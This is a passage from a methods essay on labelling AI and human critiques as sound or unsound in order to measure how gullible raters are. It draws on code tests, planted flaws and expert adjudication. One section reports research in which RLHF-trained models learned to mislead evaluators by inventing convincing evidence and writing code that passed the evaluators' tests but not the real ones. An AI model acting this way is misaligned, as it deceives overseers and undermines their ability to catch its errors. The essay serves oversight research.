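Some researchers skip the targeted test and judge a critique by what happens when a model acts on it, reasoning that a good critique should lead to a better solution. *RealCritic* (2025) has a model correct a solution using a critique, then scores the critique by whether the new solution is right. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates critics of code partly by running the programs that result from their advice. This approach also takes little work, because the experimenter needs only the program's existing tests.

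A successful repair does not prove the critique true, though, because the model making the repair can find the fault by itself. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, one critic was right that a program failed on a particular input but wrong about what it would print. A capable model, told to look at that input, would probably fix the program. The repaired program would pass its tests, and the critique would be labelled "sound" despite its false claim about the output. Even a critique that is wrong about everything might lead to a successful repair if it makes the model rewrite the program from scratch.

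An experimenter can estimate how much a critique helped by having the model revise the same answers without one. Saunders and colleagues did this with summaries. Revisions made with critiques appeared to be better than revisions made without them only when the researchers selected the most promising of several critiques. Choosing the best of eight revisions made without critiques worked about as well, possibly better. Subtracting the success rate without critiques from the rate with them gives a fairer measure of usefulness, but it doesn't measure whether the critiques are true, since a critique that gives a false reason may still draw the model's attention to the right line.

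A failed repair doesn't show that a critique is unsound either, because the model may have misunderstood it or lacked the skill to act on it. Zhang and colleagues' last filter gives some idea of how often this happens. They gave a coding agent the original human comment for each of the 481 issues with a working test, and kept the issue only if the agent's revision passed. The agent failed on more than half. Some of those tests may have been too demanding, but an experimenter who labelled a critique unsound whenever the agent failed would have mislabelled many good comments.

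### Two experiments with human raters

Test suites let experimenters give human raters problems that are hard to judge and still know which programs work. McAleese and colleagues tried this with competition problems, sampling many solutions from ChatGPT to find pairs in which one passed the tests and the other failed. They generated an AI critique of each solution and asked contractors to pick the solution that passed. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code.

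The critiques did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect an imbalance of effort. Finding a suitable pair took many attempts at a solution, while the critic, an early version, had one attempt at each critique and could not spot the bugs. Because the tests labelled only the solutions, this null result is as ambiguous as the one from the two-turn debates. The contractors may have ignored the critiques, or the effects of good and bad ones may have cancelled out.

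In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. People judged arguments and programs, without any critiques, from the same model before and after that training. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. Its output was correct if the choice matched the answer key. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the question, the passage and the argument. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program was correct only if it passed every test. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write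 and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Evaluators stated their confidence that the output was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models, one built from human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions and one from the preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

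| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model could not raise the rate by failing on different questions. After training, the rate rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points, while the model's correctness barely improved.

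The evaluators' explanations suggest how this happened. After training, the model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness instead, the false positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the increase.

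For research on gullibility, this is good evidence that training can make people approve more wrong outputs. It is less clear how much bad reasoning persuaded them. The false positive rate resembles *g*, but Wen and colleagues labelled each output as a whole and did not check the separate claims in its argument. The programs came with no argument, so an evaluator who approved a wrong one had missed a bug. If a test in APPS was faulty, some of the programs labelled wrong may have been right. However, faulty tests would tend to inflate the rate both before and after training, so they could explain the rise only if training changed how often they caused correct programs to be labelled wrong.

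### When the tests are wrong

Suppose an experimenter labels a critique sound if the program it attacks fails its tests, and unsound if the program passes. A defective test that lets wrong code pass can then cause a sound critique to be labelled unsound, while one that makes correct code fail can cause an unsound critique to be labelled sound.

| Defect | Program | Critique affected | Label it gets | What happens to a careful rater |
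|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too thin | Wrong, but passes | A true account of the fault that the tests missed | Unsound | Accepts it, so *g* goes up |
| Tests too strict | Right, but fails | A false claim that the program is faulty | Sound | Rejects it, so *s* goes down |

Strict tests are common in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems in which a model must fix a reported issue in real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In one case the tests imported a function called "get_annotation",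 which the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed immediately.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour not mentioned in the description. The original fix for one problem dealt with three issues in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one. A critic who says that a solution leaves the other two unresolved may be right about the code, but whether that is a fault depends on what the solution was supposed to do. A rater who has only the description could reasonably reject the critique.

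OpenAI picked problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 defective problems, or at least 16% of the 500. This selection also made the audit poorly suited to finding thin tests, which make problems easier to pass.

A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both defects and estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. OpenAI had recommended that benchmark as a replacement, and it withdrew the recommendation. Human reviewers identified thin tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents. The gap suggests that even careful auditors differ over how much a test suite should cover.

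Maintainers, the people who run a software project, apply a broader standard than any test suite. Four of them reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and would have rejected about half, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. They objected to some because the code was untidy, and to others because the fix did not work or broke something else. A critique that made any of these objections could be sound even though the program passed. Maintainers' decisions would also be an imperfect gold label, because the same four accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes they reviewed, all of which the projects had adopted.

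Researchers have long tried to fix inadequate test suites by adding more tests. In 2023, EvalPlus added tests to older collections of short programming problems and caught wrong programs that had passed the original tests. *TestJack* (2026) has an AI agent write additional tests for an existing benchmark and merge them with the originals. It instructs the agent to prefer a few defensible tests to many speculative ones, because a new test that goes beyond the task description can make correct code fail. An experimenter who labels critiques this way should show raters the task description that the tests rely on and drop any critique whose label depends on a requirement missing from it.

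## Critiques built around planted flaws

A summary, a legal brief or a medical paper has no test suite, so an experimenter who needs to know exactly where such a text goes wrong can put the error there deliberately. A writer inserts one mistake into a good answer and describes it as a reviewer would. This description is the *reference critique*. Other people or AI models then criticise the altered answer without seeing the reference critique. Someone compares their critiques with the reference critique and records which ones name the planted flaw.

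Whoever writes the reference critique knows it is true because they planted the flaw it describes. But they can't infer from this whether the rest of the text has other flaws.

### Misleading summaries

Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws because they could not fully interpret their main result, which was that people judged model-written summaries more harshly when they saw a model's critiques. Without the critiques, people found something to criticise in 54% of summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With them, the figures were 78% and 4.9. The critiques may have drawn people's attention to real faults. But people could adopt a critique by clicking a button, and they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted, so some may have been accepting plausible nonsense. A valid critique of a poor summary and a misleading critique of a good one would both appear in the data as an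 accepted critique and a lower rating.

To tell these apart, the researchers had people write two summaries of the same passage, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. The writers also recorded the "intended" critiques of the flawed summary, usually just one. Other people, who had not seen the passage, then listed every fault they could find, either unaided or while viewing up to eight model-written critiques. The writer of each flawed summary checked whether these lists included the intended critiques and judged whether each listed critique was valid.

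| Misleading summaries | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended critique found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid critiques per summary that raised something new | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The first row is good evidence that the model's critiques helped people find real faults. The second shows that the proportion of invalid critiques barely changed. But people submitted more critiques in total, so the number of invalid ones must have risen, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

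These results don't give a gullibility rate, because the writers judged only the critiques that people submitted, not the model's critiques that people read and ignored. For someone who adopted one invalid critique, *g* would be 1/7 if they had rejected six others and 1 if they had seen only that one. Saunders and colleagues released the critiques they had shown, so another researcher could label them and calculate *g*.

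Some rows are also more reliable than others. The writers knew what they had planted, but the 71% and 73% depend on their opinions about everything else, and people may be reluctant to admit mistakes they did not intend to make.

### Bugs inserted to fool a critic

McAleese and colleagues used planted flaws to train and test CriticGPT, their model for critiquing code. Contractors edited programs that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They were also supposed to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find.

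If planting a bug makes a program look odd, a rater can guess that the program contains a bug without thinking about the critique. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, which suggests there was no simple giveaway, but larger models did better.

After inserting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered program. Three came from AI models, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor answered these questions about each critique on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant "I'm unsure":

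- Does it point out the particular problem that the contractor described?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Does it contain at least one nitpick?
- Does it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the other critiques?

One of CriticGPT's critiques shows why the form separates these questions. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", but it only checked whether a file's location began with that name. CriticGPT correctly pointed out a security hole: a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It then warned that opening files only for reading might create vulnerabilities, which McAleese and colleagues consider an exaggeration. With separate questions, a contractor can credit the first comment and still mark the critique down for the second.

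The form is less useful for gold labels because its question about fake problems applies to the whole critique rather than to each comment. CriticGPT's standard setting produced about four comments per program, so a "yes" does not identify which comment is false.

It is still essential to ask whether a critique includes fake problems. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs were also more likely to catch the planted ones. This is unsurprising, since a critic who makes twenty complaints has a good chance of hitting any particular fault. A score based only on planted flaws would reward that critic even if most of the complaints were false.

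Contractors agreed with each other more often about whether a critique included the described bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the program was an ordinary one with a low rating, but agreed much more when it had an inserted bug and they could read the bug's description. The description makes a hard judgement more like a matching task. High agreement therefore shows that people can recognise a fault once someone has described it, but not that they would have noticed it themselves.

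Contractors also tended to rate their own critiques more highly than independent raters did. McAleese and colleagues made sure that nobody rated their own work in the final evaluation, and experimenters who use planted flaws should do the same.

McAleese and colleagues found that the inserted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than naturally occurring bugs that earlier raters had noticed in ChatGPT's code. Selection explains part of the gap, because a person had already caught every natural bug in the comparison. But the difference affected CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on inserted bugs and learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted. An experiment on raters would have a similar bias, because it would measure how people respond to critiques of the faults that contractors think of inserting, which may not be the faults that AI systems usually make.

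### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals were planting errors in papers long before chatbot evaluation began. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) tested whether reviewers do better work when the authors' names are hidden or when reviewers have to sign their reports. They took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking for signatures significantly changed that average.

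*Peer review* (Martyn, 2011) retells the experiment as a conversation between a journal editor and Socrates. A few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors, more found one or two, and quite a lot found none. Some felt tricked and were angry when they learned what the journal had done.

A larger trial, reported by Schroter, Black and colleagues in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), tested whether training helps reviewers. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of clinical trials. They sent these to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and told the reviewers that the papers were part of a study. On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more major error on average than untrained ones (3.14 or 2.96, depending on the type of training, against 2.13). Six months later the benefit was no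 longer clear.

In the follow-up analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers found on average 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in each of the three papers. They most often noticed biased randomisation, where the researchers had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. Even so, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection mentioned it, compared with over 60% of those who did.

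These trials studied people who write critiques rather than people who read them, but the results also matter to anyone who needs a text without faults. If qualified reviewers miss about two-thirds of the major errors in a paper, an expert who reads a text and finds nothing wrong has not shown that it is sound. Planting a flaw avoids this problem for that flaw only, because the experimenter knows it is there whether or not anyone notices it.

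It is better to plant one flaw than nine. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough errors to condemn the paper, so those reviewers may have been able to find the errors they missed. Planting a single flaw largely rules out this explanation for a missed flaw.

Using published papers created another difficulty, because some reviewers searched for them and found the originals. Some then assumed the work must be good, while others realised someone had corrupted it and looked harder for errors. An experimenter who plants flaws in public material should expect some raters to look it up.

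### Wrong pages and impossible statistics

Two studies from 2026 used planted flaws to test language models, and both show that an experimenter has to define carefully what counts as a flaw and what counts as finding it.

Lawyers support a claim by citing an earlier case, often with a page number. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs in three ways. The crudest alteration replaced the case with one from an unrelated document. A subtler one used another case cited in the same document. The subtlest kept the case and changed only the page number. For instance, one passage quotes a court's remark that statements "must be analyzed in context", which appears on page 364 of the opinion. Verma changed the citation to page 371, where the court describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City.

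The models caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the cited page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

Verma checked the labels by having three legal analysts judge 23 citations from each collection without knowing which ones had been altered. On average, the analysts matched the built-in labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs, with individual analysts ranging from about 70% to 96%. These rates are rough because, with so few citations, one changed verdict moves an analyst's score by about four points. Some mismatches may have occurred because, as Verma points out, a wrong page can support the claim by chance. Others may have come from a poor original citation or an analyst's mistake.

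Verma first asked a language model to write the corruptions, but it often altered text that belonged to other citations or introduced unrelated defects. A planted flaw should change as little of the text as possible, and someone should compare the original and altered versions line by line to make sure nothing else has changed.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) planted impossible statistics in short reports. One report uses data on 2,400 customers to estimate that a company keeps 75% of its customers, but its margin of error (74.97% to 75.03%) is so narrow that it would require data on millions. Another gives a *p*-value of 0.00003 for an advertising experiment in 14 regions, split into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 ways to make that split, so the smallest *p*-value the test can produce is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

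Pradhan and Goley asked six models to review these reports one at a time, and every model criticised every report, including the valid ones. Counting any criticism as a detection would have given all six models a score of 100%, even though the presence of criticism did not distinguish flawed reports from valid ones. Pradhan and Goley therefore gave credit only for naming the specific flaw. By that standard, the models caught the impossible margin of error in 95% to 100% of reviews, but the impossible *p*-value in only 0% to 23%.

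An experimenter who wanted to use the criticisms of valid reports as unsound critiques would have to check each one before labelling it. Some probably are unsound, but a general complaint about a small sample or a missing detail can be fair even when the report's statistics are possible.

The advertising example also shows that a label can be certain even when an ordinary rater has almost no way to check the critique. A rater who doesn't know this kind of test can't tell whether a critic is right about the smallest possible *p*-value. If they accept the critique, the experiment has measured their trust in the critic rather than their ability to recognise a good argument. Planted flaws are most useful when raters have the knowledge and time to check them.

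### One critique, both labels

Planting a flaw in an answer gives the experimenter a sound critique, one that points out the flaw. The same critique is unsound when paired with the original answer, which doesn't contain the flaw.

Suppose a short program calculates the average of a list of positive marks. One altered version divides the total by one less than the number of marks, and another leaves the last mark out of the total. Each error has a reference critique, and each critique can appear beside the original or either altered version.

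| Version of the program | "It divides by one too few, so the average is too high." | "It leaves out the last mark, so the average is too low." |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unsound | Unsound |
| Divides by one too few | Sound | Unsound |
| Leaves out the last mark | Unsound | Sound |

Each rater sees one of the six combinations, and the experimenter compares groups of raters. The critique about division is the same sentence whether it is labelled sound or unsound, so its length, tone and level of detail don't change. Raters who judge by style alone will therefore not distinguish the sound critique from the unsound one.

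The second error is needed because, with simpler pairs, a rater could appear to recognise a good critique while ignoring it. If the experimenter used only the original program and one altered version, the critique would be sound whenever the program was faulty, so a rater could just run the program, see a wrong average and lower the score. In the last two rows of the table the program is always wrong, so raters can't infer the label from its quality. As with the critique about the early ferry, raters have to say whether the critique is correct, because a change in score is not enough.

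Pairs of this kind need careful wording. Suppose an altered answer in the ferry quiz says that Marta went back for her *father's* coat, and the reference critique is "It was her brother's coat, not her father's." Beside the original answer, which already says "her brother's coat", this critique makes no sense, so the rater can reject it without opening the story. "The answer is wrong about whose coat it was" would make sense beside either answer, but it is vaguer than most real critiques.

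It may be better to change the story and keep the answer and critique the same. All raters see the answer "She went back for her brother's coat" and the critique "The coat was her own, not her brother's." Half of them get the original story, in which the critique is false. The other half get a version in which Marta went back for her own coat, so the critique is true. Raters can tell whether the critique is true only by reading the story. The writer must make sure that no other passage mentions whose coat it was.

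When the sound and unsound statements can't be identical, they can still be similar, as in the materials Zhu (2026) built to test an AI judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu assembled 210 short answers to science questions from sentences that each made one required point. For every such sentence, Zhu wrote a substitute of similar length on the same sub-topic that did not make the point, so the correct verdict on each point was known from how the answer was built. However, Zhu sometimes left out a point without adding its substitute, so longer answers tended to contain more of the required points (a correlation of 0.63). Anyone who builds a set like this should check afterwards whether length or some other surface feature predicts the labels.

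Moving a critique to the original version only produces unsound critiques of faults that don't exist. To produce an unsound critique of a real fault, the writer has to edit in a false reason. For the program that divides by one too few, the writer can change a single word, replacing the correct "so the average is too high" with "so the average is too low."

These unsound critiques may also be too easy to reject. Their writers were describing a real error in a different version of the text. A critic who wanted to deceive a rater about the original program would instead look for a line that is correct but looks suspicious. The gullibility rate from matched pairs may therefore be lower than the rate for critiques designed to persuade.

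### Faults nobody planted

The original version may already have faults. The programs the contractors altered were ordinary ChatGPT answers, and even answers a rater has called "flawless" can contain serious problems. The medical papers were real studies and may have had their own weaknesses.

A critique of the planted flaw is still unsound when the experimenter moves it to the original version, even if the original has flaws of its own. For example, the critique about division is false of the original averaging program even if that program crashes on an empty list. But a rater who notices the crash may lower the score because of it, so the score alone can mislead here too. Labelling every critique of the original as unsound would also be a mistake, because some might correctly report the crash.

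The altered version has a similar problem, since a critique that misses the planted flaw may still be sound. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people with access to the model's critiques made 0.24 valid new points per misleading summary, about a quarter of all their valid critiques. The medical trials counted only the errors the researchers had inserted, so a reviewer who made three fair objections to the original study but missed every planted error would have scored zero.

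A critique that names the planted flaw can still be unsound if it gives a false reason. CriticGPT's form covers only whether the critique points out the particular problem, so someone has to check the reasons separately.

Finally, the planted flaw may not be a flaw. A contractor's change to a program might not affect what it does, just as a changed page number may lead to a page that supports the claim anyway. A targeted test can rule this out for code, but a second person has to check prose. The experimenter should show this person the reference critique with each version in turn, without saying which is the original, and ask whether the critique is true of that version. It would be unwise to rely on them to find the error in the altered text themselves, since the *BMJ*'s reviewers overlooked most of the errors in front of them.

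## Critiques judged one by one by experts

Experimenters who want to use real critiques of research papers, whether from scientists or AI systems, usually have to ask experts in the subject to judge whether each one is right. Most of these critiques come with no record of whether they are right, unlike planted flaws, which are described by the person who planted them, and usually no program can check them.

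Experts often disagree about these decisions, so the experimenter also needs *adjudication*, a way of settling disputed labels by discussion, a further expert or a fixed rule. Four recent projects have labelled critiques of research papers, and they differ widely in how much adjudication they did.

### From a review to a label

The experimenter first has to find the version of the paper that the critic read, because authors often fix faults before publication. Kim and colleagues chose papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for which the original manuscripts were public. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) used papers that the AI conference NeurIPS had rejected, because NeurIPS publishes only the final versions of accepted papers.

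Next, someone splits each review into single critiques, so that all the experts judge the same pieces. Kim and colleagues split reviews along the reviewers' own bullet points, numbering and paragraph breaks. In Ou and colleagues' study, six of the annotators each marked the critiques in the same five reviews, and their selections matched only moderately (0.52 on average, where 1 means identical passages).

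The experts must know the subject well. Kim and colleagues sent each candidate a list of ten papers and asked which ones they felt qualified to judge. Even so, one scientist wrote beside three critiques of the same paper, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." The form offered only "Correct" and "Not Correct", and all three critiques were recorded as correct. A third option, "cannot judge", would have kept them out of the gold labels.

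The experts should not know who wrote a critique. Kim and colleagues identified the AI reviewers as AI on their forms, so a scientist's opinion of AI could have biased the labels in either direction. Even without the names, the scientists could have told the critiques apart by format, because the AI ones consisted of a claim followed by annotated quotations and the human ones were ordinary paragraphs. An experimenter can have someone rewrite all the critiques in one format, provided the experts and the raters see the same rewritten text.

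At least two experts then label each critique independently, giving separate verdicts on the fault and the reasons and noting the evidence that decided them. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) also sent disputed items back to each annotator without revealing the others' answers, and asked for changes only where the annotator had clearly made a mistake. This catches slips before a confident colleague can persuade anyone to change their answer.

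If the experts still disagree, they show each other their evidence. If they still disagree after that, a third expert judges the critique without seeing their labels and then reads both sides. The third expert may find something that changes the outvoted expert's mind, but a two-to-one vote alone does not settle the question. If the disagreement remains, the critique has a *contested label*, meaning one that competent experts dispute after seeing the evidence. The experimenter should leave the critique out of the gold set but keep a record of it, including each expert's label from before the discussion.

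Without such a record, a final label can hide a disagreement between annotators. Three of Ryu and colleagues' annotators rated whether a paper already answered a reviewer's question, from 1 (it clearly did) to 5 (it did not). They gave 2, 2 and 5, and the final label was 2, which does not show that one of them disagreed.

Ryu and colleagues' project came closest of the four to this procedure. Kim and colleagues collected two independent labels for some of their critiques but did not resolve the disagreements, and Ou and colleagues collected only one label for each critique in their main set.

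### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 critiques

Kim and colleagues ran by far the largest of the projects that recruited new experts. Their 45 scientists came from 25 institutions and included 23 faculty members and 9 doctoral students. They spent 469 hours judging 2,960 critiques of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. Each paper's critiques came from up to three of the journal's reviewers and from three AI systems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI systems could search the web and read the paper's supplementary files and code, and each wrote at most five critiques per paper.

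For each critique, the scientists answered the three questions described earlier, about correctness, significance (on a three-level scale) and evidence. They stopped if they judged the critique incorrect or not significant.

The first question, whether the main point is "correct and clearly stated", is an imperfect test of whether the critique is sound. Scientists had to choose "Not Correct" if they had even a slight doubt or if any part of the main point was unclear, so a true but badly worded critique could get the same label as a false one. A "Correct" label also does not guarantee that the critique's reasons are true, because only the third question covered the supporting evidence.

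| Reviewer | Correct | Enough evidence | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer ranked best | 92.3% | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Human reviewer ranked worst | 79.1% | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 89.5% | 50.2% |

These are averages across papers, and the evidence column covers only the critiques that reached the third question. The AI systems' critiques were correct less often than the best human reviewer's, but their correct critiques were more often significant. None of the AI systems differed significantly from the worst human reviewer in correctness.

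The human figures partly reflect how the scientists chose the best and worst reviewers. The scientists ranked each paper's reviewers after judging all the critiques, and a scientist will tend to give a higher rank to a reviewer whose points they have just accepted.

Most of the critiques were correct, whoever wrote them. Even on the AI systems' critiques, only 211 of the scientists' 1,377 verdicts (15%) were "Not Correct". An experimenter who takes critiques from real reviews will therefore have few unsound ones, and the labels on those are much less reliable than the labels on sound ones.

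### What 85.8% agreement can hide

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently labelled every critique, giving 908 critiques with two labels. Both scientists called 743 of these correct and 36 incorrect, so they agreed on 779 (85.8%). They disagreed about the other 129.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Two people who each call 89% of critiques correct, but choose them at random, will agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this level:

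*kappa* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts gave 1,816 verdicts on the 908 critiques, and 201 of these (11.1%) were "Not Correct". If both experts used that label equally often, chance agreement is 0.889² + 0.111² = 0.803. With observed agreement of 0.858, kappa is (0.858 − 0.803) ÷ (1 − 0.803) = 0.28, the value that Kim and colleagues report.

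They also report Gwet's AC1, which has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, its chance term is twice the product of their shares, here 2 × 0.111 × 0.889 = 0.197. AC1 is then (0.858 − 0.197) ÷ (1 − 0.197) = 0.82. Its rationale is that experts rarely guess when almost every item belongs under the same label, so luck explains little of their agreement.

The same 908 pairs of labels therefore show "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1 on the usual verbal scale. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be low when one label dominates, even if the experts seldom disagree. AC1 is a reasonable summary of the whole set, but an experimenter who needs unsound critiques has to know how often, when one expert calls a critique incorrect, the other agrees.

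The published percentages imply that when one expert calls a critique incorrect, the other agrees 36% of the time, assuming that both call 11.1% of critiques incorrect. The experts disagree about 14.2% of critiques. Because the two rates are equal, half of these disagreements (7.1% of all critiques) are cases where the first expert says "incorrect" and the second says "correct". That leaves 11.1 − 7.1 = 4.0% that both call incorrect, and 4.0 ÷ 11.1 is 36%. The same calculation gives 92% agreement for "correct" verdicts.

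The counts also give 36%, because the 36 critiques that both experts rejected account for 72 of the 201 "Not Correct" verdicts. This is an average over the two experts. If one was stricter, the figure would be lower for that expert's verdicts and higher for the other's.

An appendix to the study reports agreement separately for critiques by human and AI reviewers, and the underlying counts follow from its figures.

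| Critiques written by | Both "correct" | Split | Both "incorrect" | Agreement | Kappa | "Incorrect" verdicts that the other expert shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 470 | 87 | 11 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 20% |
| AI reviewers | 273 | 42 | 25 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 54% |
| All | 743 | 129 | 36 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 36% |

When an expert rejected a critique by a human reviewer, the second expert agreed only one time in five. Random labelling would have produced agreement about one time in ten. The experts agreed much more often about which AI critiques were wrong, perhaps because the quotations made those critiques easier to check. But both experts knew that an AI system had written them, and may have shared suspicions about them.

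The other 55 papers had only one expert each. If the 36% holds for them too, a second expert would have rejected only about a third of the critiques that the first one rejected. An experimenter who labelled all of these unsound would often count a rater as gullible for agreeing with the second expert.

Using only critiques that both experts reject is safer but takes a lot of expert time. Such critiques made up 4% of the doubly labelled set, so collecting 100 of them would mean labelling about 2,500 critiques twice each. The scientists averaged roughly seven minutes per judgement, so this would take about 600 hours, not counting any discussion or third opinion.

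### Judging the premises separately

Ou and colleagues' annotators agreed even less. In a pilot, five of them rated each critique in five reviews of AI papers from 1 to 5 for how well founded it was. Ou and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works for any number of raters, and on an ordered scale it counts ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

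Alpha for whether a critique was right was about 0.18. The paper's table gives 0.13, apparently because two figures were swapped. The annotators agreed much more on a critique's subject, with an alpha of 0.78 for whether it concerned the paper's novelty and 0.52 for whether it concerned related work. Five reviews are too few to estimate agreement precisely, and the 168 critiques in the main set can't help because each has only one label.

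Ryu and colleagues noticed that annotators gave different verdicts when a critique mixed true and false statements, because they weighted its parts differently. To make the question easier, they had a language model rewrite each argued critique as a list of premises and a conclusion, including premises the reviewer had left unstated. A logic program checked that the conclusion followed from the premises, and the model checked that the list still expressed the reviewer's argument. If either check failed, the model tried again, up to ten times.

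Fifteen graduate students in AI, in groups of three with shared research interests, then rated the premises from 1 to 5. One reviewer had complained that a paper's title and abstract were misleading because its method merely combined a stock instruction, "let's do this step by step", with different examples. All three annotators gave a 5 to the premise that the method used this instruction. Their ratings confirm that premise but don't settle whether the title was misleading.

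A critique counted as *misinformed* if it was false or if any of its premises scored 1 or 2, and 15.2% of the critiques were misinformed. Of the reviewers' questions, 26.4% were already answered in the paper under review.

This rule comes close to the definition of an unsound critique, but it also makes labelling errors add up. The argued critiques had about four premises each, so if annotators wrongly marked 2% of true premises as false, about 8% of critiques with only true premises would count as misinformed. Taking the median of three ratings reduces this risk, and an experimenter could reduce it further by rechecking every premise marked false in an otherwise sound critique.

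Agreement was better than in Ou and colleagues' pilot but still uneven. Alpha ranged from 0.25 to 0.66 across the five groups, with a median of 0.49. These figures seem to have been calculated after the private recheck, so the annotators' first answers probably agreed less. Ryu and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to two annotators, both in the groups with the lowest agreement, who were less familiar with their assigned papers. This is a good reason to match experts to papers carefully.

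### Labels from authors' replies

At many AI conferences, authors reply publicly to their reviewers, and a senior reviewer then writes a *meta-review* that weighs the discussion and recommends a decision. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) used these documents in place of new expert judgements. Language models split the reviews of 3,900 papers into about 135,000 separate opinions. They looked for opinions that the paper's authors rejected or another reviewer contradicted, and used the meta-review to decide who was right. In about three-quarters of the papers, this method found at least one mistaken opinion through an author's reply.

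The method makes very large sets possible, but authors have a reason to dispute any damaging critique, and they may also politely accept a wrong one to avoid annoying a reviewer who controls their score. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses errors when authors reply mildly or not at all. Meta-reviews often skip the disputed points. A language model rated how well they covered the main disputes at only 2.6 to 2.9 out of 5.

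Doctoral students in machine learning checked the labels for 50 papers. They agreed with 81% of the labels that came from conflicts between reviewers, but only 67% of those that came from conflicts with authors. In the second group, agreement was 80% for accepted papers and 50% for rejected ones, no better than chance. Deng and colleagues explain that when a meta-review was negative but did not discuss the disputed point, the students tended to side with the reviewer.

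The rejection may also have influenced the students, so we can't tell from the 50% which labels were wrong. Answer-derived labels have the same weakness, because a verdict on the whole paper replaces a verdict on the critique. Experts who label critiques should therefore not know whether the paper was accepted.

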